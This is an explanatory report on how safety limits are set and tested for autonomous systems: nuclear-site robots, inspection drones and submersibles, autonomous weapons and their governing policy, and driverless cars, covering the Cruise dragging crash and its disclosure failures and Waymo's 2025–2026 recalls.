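Robots on oil and gas sites face the same hazard as hydrogen posed in the storage pond, but on a larger scale. An electric spark or a hot motor can ignite leaking gas. The European ATEX rules divide such sites into zones according to how often an explosive mixture is likely to be present, and equipment must meet the requirements for its zone. Manufacturers meet them by sealing casings and limiting temperature and electrical energy. Like the whiskers, these measures work regardless of what the software does. But a robot built for a low-risk zone must not enter a higher-risk one, so its navigation becomes part of the safety case unless a door or a step keeps it out.

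In September 2018 the Swiss company ANYbotics tested its four-legged ANYmal robot for a week on a North Sea platform belonging to the electricity grid operator TenneT. Only the company has described the inspections as autonomous. The platform converts electricity from wind farms, so the trial did not show how the robot would perform in an explosive atmosphere. The trial was also so short that a robot needing serious help as often as the one in the fusion hall would have about a 30 per cent chance of completing it without any, if its failures came at random.

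Underwater vehicles that follow pipelines have to be more independent, because radio barely penetrates seawater and sound carries little data. A supervisor on a ship often cannot see what the vehicle detects in time to stop it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report on an academic workshop, describes a low-cost vehicle that follows a pipe or cable by sonar, without satellite navigation and in currents it cannot fully predict. Engineers verified both the neural networks that interpret the sonar and parts of the control system. They also added monitors that run during the mission. This was a research study, so it does not show how often such vehicles fail in regular use.

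The Italian contractor Saipem says its Hydrone-R vehicle stayed underwater for more than five months at Equinor's Njord field off Norway. This is also a vendor's figure, and it does not show how many tasks the vehicle completed or how often people had to help. British law requires pipeline operators to keep their pipelines in good repair but leaves the choice of inspection method largely to them. Physical conditions limit the vehicles more strictly than the law does. In an underwater example discussed by Abeywickrama and colleagues, a vehicle with a fault or a low battery returns to the surface, which is a reasonable safe state only if no ship is in the way.

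Drones that inspect power lines are limited mainly by the requirement to keep them in sight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's standard rules for small drones require the pilot or an observer to watch the drone so that it can avoid other aircraft. In 2018 the utility Xcel Energy obtained permission to fly drones out of sight to inspect lines near Denver. In August 2025 the agency proposed a general rule to replace such case-by-case permissions. The policy of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority treats the air within about 15 metres of a power line as a place where other aircraft are unlikely to be. A drone that stays there therefore has less need to detect them, just as a robot in a strong container has less need to control its arm.

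The same academic workshop considered a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no satellite navigation and a crash could start a fire. If the drone loses its radio link, it retraces its path and lands. Engineers tested this procedure in a laboratory and in simulation.

### Does confinement defeat the purpose?

A robot that follows a route somebody has mapped in advance and stops whenever it touches something is not much more capable than an automatic trolley. It cannot go round a fallen pipe, and somebody may have to fetch it after it stops. Anderson and Dennis acknowledge that their first approach does not allow all the benefits of autonomy. A stronger glovebox or a second set of sensors also costs money, and existing plants may have no room for either.

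Operators reply that most of the benefit comes from keeping people out. Sellafield Ltd says its robots can stay in hazardous areas for longer than people, repeat inspections consistently and reduce the amount of discarded protective clothing. The fusion trial partly supports this, since people would have entered the hall only six times in 81 missions even if every serious or fatal intervention had required entry. But a remotely driven robot would also have kept people out. Autonomy mainly saved the driver's time, about 33 minutes a day in the trial. The saving would matter much more on a site with dozens of robots, provided they did not all need help at once.

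Confinement can also make imperfect software useful. In one project that ONR examined, software picks out particular items from mixed nuclear waste, and a conventional radiation detector then checks the items it picked. The software currently detects about 80 per cent of the items, far too few for it to work alone. Going by ONR's description, the detector should catch wrongly picked items more reliably than items the software missed. The public body that owns Britain's old nuclear sites forecasts that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million. The present manual process sends no items to the wrong place, so the new one has to be faster without being less accurate.

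ONR suggests starting such systems under strict controls and removing those that experience shows to be unnecessary. Companies would have to design for this from the start, because they would have no grounds for relaxing controls without measuring how the robot performs. They would need to record every time the guard operated or a person stepped in, even when nothing went wrong.

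## How armed forces have limited autonomous weapons

Armed forces cannot confine a missile behind a wall, as a nuclear site can a robot, because it has to leave its launcher. They instead restrict what a weapon may attack, where and for how long it may search, when its automatic mode is on, whose approval it needs and how somebody can stop it. Most of these limits are older than modern AI. Forces introduced some after accidents, and others because they were taking a weapon into a different war from the one it was built for.

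### Target type: the Brimstone missile

British planners wanted Brimstone, an air-launched missile that entered service in 2005, to destroy columns of Soviet-style tanks. The pilot does not have to pick out a particular tank, because the missile scans the ground ahead with radar, compares the echoes with stored features of armoured vehicles and ignores whatever does not match. The crew can confine the search to a chosen area, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no suitable target there.

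Restricting a weapon to one type of target works when its sensor can distinguish that type from the things it must not hit. Radar can distinguish a tank from a car, but not an insurgent's pick-up truck from a farmer's. In Afghanistan the Taliban had no tank columns and moved among civilians, and British rules of engagement required a person to identify each target. The Royal Air Force therefore ordered a version of the missile with a laser seeker as well as the radar, and had it in service by 2008. In laser mode, somebody in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile flies to the reflected light.

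No publicly known accident prompted the change, and the air force kept the radar mode, although people sometimes cite the change as proof that this mode had failed. In September 2011, according to press reports at the time, Tornado aircraft fired about two dozen radar-guided Brimstones at an armoured column in the Libyan desert and destroyed seven or eight vehicles. The targets were military vehicles far from any town, similar to those the designers had in mind.

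### Area and time: the anti-ship Tomahawk

In the 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could attack ships about 460 kilometres away. A crew would fire it towards the reported position of a Soviet vessel, where it would fly a search pattern and attack a ship that its radar found. It had no data link, so the crew could not correct its course or call it back.

At about 880 kilometres an hour, the flight took roughly half an hour. A warship moving at 30 knots can travel 29 kilometres in that time, so when the missile arrived, its target could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,600 square kilometres. A merchant ship could also have entered that area. Searching a smaller area would have lowered the risk to other ships but made the missile more likely to find nothing.

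The Navy never fired this missile in combat and withdrew it in the early 1990s. In his book *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre quotes a retired naval officer who recalled doubts about how much the situation would change between launch and arrival. Nobody has shown that these doubts caused the withdrawal. By then the Soviet fleet was also no longer the main threat, and the Navy wanted missiles for attacking targets on land. It has since developed a new anti-ship Tomahawk that can receive updates in flight, which reduces the risk of relying on outdated information without shortening the missile's range.

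### Firing mode: guns that defend ships

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships use as their last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches for, tracks and fires at targets by itself, but the crew can stop it. Three accidents that are often cited together as evidence that the gun is dangerous had different causes.

- In October 1989 the USS El Paso used its Phalanx to hit a target drone in an exercise. The gun fired again at the falling drone, and some rounds struck the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer.
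- In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. A Pentagon report on depleted uranium, which the rounds contained, describes the incident. Retellings in which the gun mistook the battleship for a missile are wrong.
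- In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for it. Both crew members survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's reach, so this was not simply a machine choosing the wrong target.

A crew can reduce such risks by leaving automatic mode off until it expects an attack, but the USS Stark had its Phalanx in standby when Iraqi missiles hit it in 1987. US officials said that a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely stopped a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship in January 2024, but did not say which mode the gun was in. The three accidents and the Stark attack show why crews need to be able to change modes quickly. The accident rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how many hours Phalanx guns have spent in automatic mode.

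### Operator approval: South Korean sentry guns

South Korea tested an armed sentry, the SGR-A1, along its border with North Korea in 2010. It detects people with cameras and tracks them with a machine gun. The manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that year that the gun could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Popular accounts say it shoots intruders on its own, and other reports mention an automatic firing mode. The company's statement and the reports of such a mode could both be accurate if the design allowed it and the army did not use it, but no public test has shown whether the gun can fire automatically.

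The first-hand evidence is better for a larger South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II. An engineer at its manufacturer, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared it might make a mistake. An operator now has to unlock the gun and approve the shot. This is the company's account of its own product, although it had little reason to invent its customers' doubts.

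Few people have a legitimate reason to be in the strip between the two Koreas, so anyone the camera detects there is much more likely to be an intruder than someone on an ordinary street. But some people who cross are defectors. The software can recognise a human shape but not the person's reason for being there, and requiring an operator's approval gives the operator time to find out.

### Ability to abort: SWORDS and the Lohatlha gun

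In 2007 the US Army sent three small tracked robots with machine guns, called SWORDS, to Iraq. An operator drove each robot and fired its gun by remote control, so they were not autonomous weapons. At a conference in April 2008, Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for them, said that a gun had started moving when nobody intended it to. The magazine Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled the robots out, and people went on to exaggerate the story, saying that a robot had turned its gun on American soldiers.

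The magazine then published a correction. According to the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, the robots were still in Iraq, and the only three unintended movements had happened in tests before the Army certified the design in 2006. A loose wire caused one, and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, the robot slid back on a steep slope after a motor overheated and shut down. The manufacturer had an interest in giving this account, but Fahey's remark does not contradict it, since he did not say that the movement happened in Iraq. No public record shows that a SWORDS robot fired without a command.

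A more serious accident happened on 12 October 2007 at Lohatlha in South Africa, where a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured more than a dozen during an exercise. The South African defence ministry's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a small pin that had sheared. According to accounts based on the inquiry, the crew was firing at ground targets under manual control when the gun swung to one side and fired a single burst of about 20 rounds. Early press reports had suggested a computer fault and described the gun swinging in a full circle until it had emptied two 250-round magazines. Many later writers treated the accident as a case of a robotic gun going out of control.

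The difference affects how an abort should be designed. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, so emptying the magazines would take 27 seconds, and somebody might have reached a switch in that time. Firing twenty rounds from two barrels takes about one second, which is too fast for anyone to react. A physical stop that keeps the barrels from turning towards people would work in either case, because it does not depend on the crew, the software or the gearbox.

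### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main U.S. policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than any tank of a given model.

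The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not fix what level is appropriate. Contrary to common claims, it neither bans such weapons nor always requires a human in the loop. A commander who activates a weapon in a certain area for ten minutes may be exercising appropriate judgement without approving any particular shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 phrase about human judgement without clearing up its ambiguity. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development.

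The directive's testing requirements are more concrete. Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. If the weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further instructions from an operator. The old anti-ship Tomahawk could not request instructions. After a software change, the responsible service must check that the change has not weakened the safety features. The directive sets no maximum error rate, and it states that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

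Some autonomous weapons also need a special review before formal development and another before fielding, and three senior officials must approve each time. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially. Such a rule would have applied to a step like reusing Safeguard's engagement logic in Patriot.

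Several groups of weapons are exempt from the special review, though not from testing or legal review. They include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attacks or saturation attacks (many missiles or drones arriving together). The defensive exemption covers only weapons that target equipment ("materiel"), not people. The table shows how the wording would apply to the weapons above, although some are foreign and others have left service.

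| Weapon and use | Category | Special review |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, defending its own ship | Autonomous, supervised | Exempt |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk fired at one known flotilla, with no other ship likely to be in view | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| The same missile sent to find any ship of a certain type | Autonomous | Required |
| Brimstone following an operator's laser | Manually guided | Outside the directive |
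| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Autonomous | Required |

The same Tomahawk appears in two categories because the directive classifies weapons by how a force uses them as well as by their hardware. The exemption for defence covers the kind of task Patriot was doing in 2003, so the special review would not necessarily have caught Patriot's problems. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases.

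On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed yearly after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In early December, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have changed its policy without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine the same year.

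### Changes at the Pentagon in 2026

The Pentagon approved the new doctrine in April, and Bloomberg News revealed it in June in an article that NDTV carried. A chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It says the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation cannot replace human thinking.

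In response, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two positions are compatible if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But Patriot and Phalanx can already select and engage targets in their automatic modes, so the official's statement can be true only if "AI" excludes their older, rule-based software, or if "critical" decisions exclude individual shots. Monitoring is also a weaker safeguard than approval, because people are poor at noticing rare errors.

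On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots for all the services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes it as part of a shift from expensive weapons to cheaper autonomous ones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November called for a candidate for commander to be sent to the president by 7 January 2027 and for an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

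The command does not yet exist, and Vincent writes that it needs authorisation in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president could create it under existing powers, but that the budget and buying authority Hegseth wants may need legislation. Neither the announcement nor the memo specifies who must approve a shot. The command could still affect safety by putting many more weapons into service. The Army has already ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 fiscal year.

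In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste and warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing an accident in an allied country, so that the ally would withdraw permission for American bases or flights.

### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

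The UN conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Its text says "develop" because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Red Cross committee wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

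The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In the meantime, the existing laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whether or not a machine picks the target.

### The case for looser limits

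Speed is the strongest reason to let a weapon fire without approval. Suppose 20 missiles will reach a ship within a minute, and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve shots at only 12 of them, leaving eight unanswered. Adding operators helps only if they can divide the targets without confusion. Approving the whole group at once would be much faster, and under Directive 3000.09 the weapon would still be semi-autonomous if the operator had selected that specific group. The case for automatic firing is therefore clearest when new missiles keep appearing and nobody can identify a group in advance.

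Jamming is another reason to give drones autonomy, because a drone that needs a person's approval becomes useless when an enemy blocks its radio link, unless it can finish the attack alone. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, so both sides have a strong incentive to keep them working. Some crews there avoid radio by steering drones through a thin optical fibre. This preserves human control, but the fibre can break, and its length limits the drone's range.

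On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, a New York Times investigation found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that its onboard software then chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian commanders and experts, not from the drone's operators. If this account is right, people had already chosen to attack the station, so requiring an operator to approve the final target would not necessarily have saved anyone.

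Supporters of autonomy also argue that machines could reduce mistakes. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that automatic checks against public maps might reveal anomalies for a person to review. That is a good reason to give operators more information, but it does not by itself justify removing them.

### The case for keeping them

Misidentification is the best-documented danger. A Tornado was shot down in 2003, for example, and the Jarrett fired at chaff. Enemies make such errors more likely by designing decoys to match the features a weapon uses to identify targets. Because a weapon that handles existing decoys may still be fooled by new ones, the directive calls for tests against opponents who adapt.

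Identical weapons can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking a wrong target. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will attack wrong targets, and almost never more than 25. Suppose instead that the software on every drone misidentifies one unusual object, such as a civilian lorry carrying long pipes, as a target, and that each operation has a 1 per cent chance of taking the drones past such lorries. The average is still ten errors per operation, but 99 operations out of 100 have none and the remaining one has 1,000.

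A test report that gives only the average error rate cannot distinguish these cases. An error shared by every drone is a common-cause failure, like those in reactor protection. As with reactors, an army could reduce the risk through variety, by mixing drones with different sensors and software, although this would make production and maintenance more expensive. It could also send the drones in small groups and check each group's results before launching the next. These checks are most useful early in a campaign, when nobody yet knows which objects cause errors.

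People also make shared errors, as the Patriot crews of 2003 did after learning the same habits from the same courses. But crews differ in experience and can hear about one another's mistakes, and commanders restricted every Patriot battery after the second aircraft was lost. A thousand drones with the same software could repeat an error before the first report reached headquarters. A single correction can repair every weapon that shares the software, and the directive requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly. However, a correction helps only the weapons that have not yet flown, and a bad update would spread just as widely.

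Opponents of looser limits also worry about accountability. If nobody chose the particular person or vehicle that a weapon hit, it may be hard to show that an individual acted wrongly. American policy holds commanders responsible, and the law of war still binds the state. Investigators therefore have somebody to question, but blaming a commander may be unfair if the commander relied on test results that did not reveal the fault. Recording why the weapon selected each target, and who set its limits, would help more than a general statement that somebody is responsible.

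### Nuclear weapons

States treat the decision to use nuclear weapons separately. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use such weapons. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had included a similar rule. The public part of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, and rescinding the guidance did not in itself withdraw the statement with China.

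## Where a driverless vehicle may operate and how it stops

Companies limit where, when and in what conditions a driverless car may operate, much as armed forces limit an autonomous weapon. A Brimstone missile that finds no suitable target destroys itself, but a driverless taxi that can no longer continue has to stop somewhere, often among drivers who do not expect it to.

### Writing the domain down

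A company has to describe its cars' operational design domain precisely enough for software to check it. The description includes a map. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where a driverless car may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers there. A CPUC map shows the parts of Northern California that the DMV added to Waymo's domain on 21 November 2025.

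The other conditions need limits too. The table gives a domain for an invented city robotaxi.

| Condition | Limit | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped city streets; no motorways | Its position on a stored map |
| Speed | Streets with limits up to 40 mph | The same map |
| Weather | No snow or ice; rain up to 10 mm an hour; sensors can see at least 60 metres | Forecasts and its own sensors |
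| Light | Day, or night on streets with lighting | Clock and map |
| Traffic | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians; no closed lanes, floods or emergency scenes | Cameras, radar and lidar must recognise them |
| Connectivity | Mobile signal at the start of the trip | Signal strength |

These limits depend on one another. At 40 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road needs about 49 metres to stop. At 65 mph it needs about 120 metres. If fog cuts its sensors' range to 80 metres, the car can still drive safely on a city street but not at full speed on a motorway. A company that later adds motorways to this domain therefore cannot keep the same visibility limit.

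Suppose somebody orders this taxi at 5 p.m. The dispatch software checks that both ends of the trip are on the map, finds a route without motorways and checks the forecast, which is for 4 millimetres of rain an hour. It accepts the trip. Halfway there, the rain reaches 8 millimetres an hour and is still getting heavier. If the car waits until the rain passes the 10-millimetre limit, it will have to find a place to stop in conditions that its designers excluded. The company needs a warning level below the limit so that the car starts looking earlier.

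### How a car can leave its domain without noticing

Map limits are the easiest to enforce, because the route planner never chooses a road outside the map. Rain and signal strength are measurable, although a forecast can be wrong about one street. Closed lanes and emergency scenes are much harder, because the car has to recognise them, and if it doesn't, it also can't detect that it has left its operating domain.

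Some conditions are missing from the list altogether. In March 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors (GM), hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cummings writes in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, in IEEE Spectrum, that the software had guessed where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected lidar data that showed its true position. A domain that allows "buses" would have included this one, and only somebody who knew how the software modelled buses would have thought to list articulated buses separately.

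Engineers can look for indirect signs of an unlisted condition. Two sensors may disagree, the software may keep changing its classification of an object, or the planner may find no acceptable path. Any of these can trigger a fallback, even if no one identified the condition in advance. But this method works only if the software detects its own uncertainty. In the case of the bus, the sensors disagreed, and the software resolved the conflict by relying on the wrong one.

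A fleet that makes more trips will also meet rare conditions more often. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 trips might never appear in a test programme of 20,000 trips, but a fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week would meet it about five times a week.

### From a fault to a stop

Suppose the invented taxi's main lidar fails on a 40 mph street. A fallback would then go roughly as follows.

1. The car detects the fault, for example because the lidar stops sending data, and works out what it can still do. Cameras and radar still cover the road ahead, but it can no longer measure gaps at the side precisely.
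2. It ranks its options. It could finish the trip slowly, drive to a car park, pull over at the kerb, stop in its lane or brake hard at once.
3. It chooses the best option that its remaining equipment can complete. Without the lidar, finishing the trip would take too long on weakened sensors. The car therefore slows down and looks for a clear stretch of kerb, with stopping in its lane as a reserve.
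4. It reaches a minimal risk condition, stationary with its brakes applied and its hazard lights on.
5. It calls for help. A remote assistant checks on the passenger, and a roadside team comes if the car cannot drive on.

The ranking depends on the fault. If the brakes are losing pressure, a short stop in the lane may be safer than a long search for a parking space. The ranking also depends on the surroundings, and the car's information about them may be wrong.

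### Why stopping can create a danger

Dropping the control rods almost always makes a reactor safer, but a car that stops in a lane becomes an obstacle. If a motorway lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, about 250 drivers will come up behind the stopped car in ten minutes. If one driver in 10,000 fails to notice a stationary car in time, the chance of a crash in that time is about 2.5 per cent. On a quiet street with 60 vehicles an hour, it would be about 0.1 per cent.

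In June 2022 a Cruise car began a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, then braked and stopped in the middle of the junction. According to Cummings, the car's software had predicted that an approaching Toyota Prius would turn, which was physically impossible at its speed. The Prius drove straight on and hit the Cruise car, injuring people in both. Completing the turn would have been safer than stopping.

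Stopped cars also block other people. Cummings describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre, and a firefighter who broke a Cruise car's window to get it away from an emergency. During the San Francisco power outage of 2025, stationary Waymo cars held up an ambulance and several buses. These stops may not have endangered anyone inside the cars, so a company that judges a stop only by its passengers' safety will underestimate the harm.

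Some of the car's equipment therefore has to keep working after a fault. A reactor that loses power shuts down, but a moving car needs power to steer to the kerb. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault, at least long enough for the car to reach a safe place. During a 30-second pull-over, the car needs steering, brakes, electricity and enough sensing to avoid a cyclist beside it. Designers usually provide a second steering motor, brake circuit, power supply and computer.

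Hidden faults are the main weakness of such backups, as they were in the Deepwater Horizon's control pods. Suppose a backup steering motor fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it breaks during those 30 seconds is less than one in a million. But if it can fail silently and the car tests it only every ten hours, the average chance that it is already broken when needed is 0.0001 × 10 / 2, or one in 2,000, by the formula for a single reactor channel. Testing it every half-hour, for instance between trips, would reduce this to one in 40,000. A shared battery or cable could still disable both motors.

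### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in a hit-and-run and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was severely injured but survived.

The street was within the car's operating domain, but the car's fallback failed. The car had hit the woman with its front, but the software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to clear the lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had struck her and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian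 20 feet*. Together these errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over is sensible after a car scrapes another, because staying in the lane risks a second crash, but moving the car can be catastrophic if somebody is under the wheels. A human driver who felt the impact would probably have got out to look, or at least remembered that a person had just been in front of the car, whereas the Cruise car had no equivalent check before it moved.

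On 7 November Cruise recalled its software, which, in words quoted in a summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), could pull over "instead of remaining stationary when a pullover is not the desired post-collision" response. Staying put more often means some cars will now wait in traffic after minor bumps. That seems a worthwhile trade-off at city speeds, where other drivers have more time to avoid a stopped car, but the balance is less obvious on a motorway.

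#### What Cruise told the regulators

The most detailed account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Some of them briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV that day. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly.

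At the time, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the accident. They showed journalists a video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. Fortune (2024) adds that early messages to some regulators said only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

Other facts favour Cruise. NHTSA received the full video within hours, and employees said they had discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose it. However, Cruise and GM were the firm's clients. It interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the officials they had briefed, and it could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that the report describes Cruise's internal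 discussions at length but not GM's. Even if Cruise intended to disclose the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, it left regulators to discover it for themselves.

The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars, and in December the CPUC ordered the company to explain why it should not face penalties. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The Justice Department opened an investigation, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month.

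On its own, the software error might have led to a recall and a few weeks off the road for Cruise. The company's apparent concealment did far more damage, because a regulator that expands a company's operating domain in steps has to rely on the company's own reports of what went wrong in the previous step.

### Recalls at the edges of the domain

Waymo has since had repeated trouble with conditions that ordinary drivers meet only occasionally. The table lists five recalls it filed with NHTSA.

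| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software update |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | Limits by weather and place; final remedy still in development at filing |
| 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed in motorway construction zones | Software update and operational changes |
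| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed motorway lanes | Temporary limits; final remedy still in development |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Losing track of an officer's signal at a junction | Software update |

The vehicle counts include all cars that ran the affected software, whether or not they malfunctioned, and most of the cars appear in more than one row. Waymo owns all of them and can change their software remotely. It had finished updating its cars to fix the school bus problem two weeks before it decided to classify the update as a recall.

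#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had programmed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and the software could then determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and should move. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the release, so a software change can make a car unsafe even when its operating domain stays the same.

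Austin's school district wanted a simpler remedy and on 20 November 2025 asked Waymo to stop driving from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (Community Impact, 2025). The vehicles would not have needed to recognize buses to follow this limit, but it would have removed more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours.

The software update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a mistake that Senator Markey's staff later cited. Five human drivers also passed the bus. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents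 it was reviewing had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both can be true if later changes worked better than the original remedy.

#### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, but a camera or lidar cannot easily measure the depth of muddy water from its surface.

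Waymo narrowed the domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads where flooding was likely. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests that predicting which roads will flood is not much easier than recognising floodwater.

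#### Closed lanes and traffic officers

In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May seven more drove between the cones of closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the cars either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving priority to avoiding other motorway hazards over staying out of it. Waymo stopped motorway driving, updated the software and began returning to motorways on 25 June.

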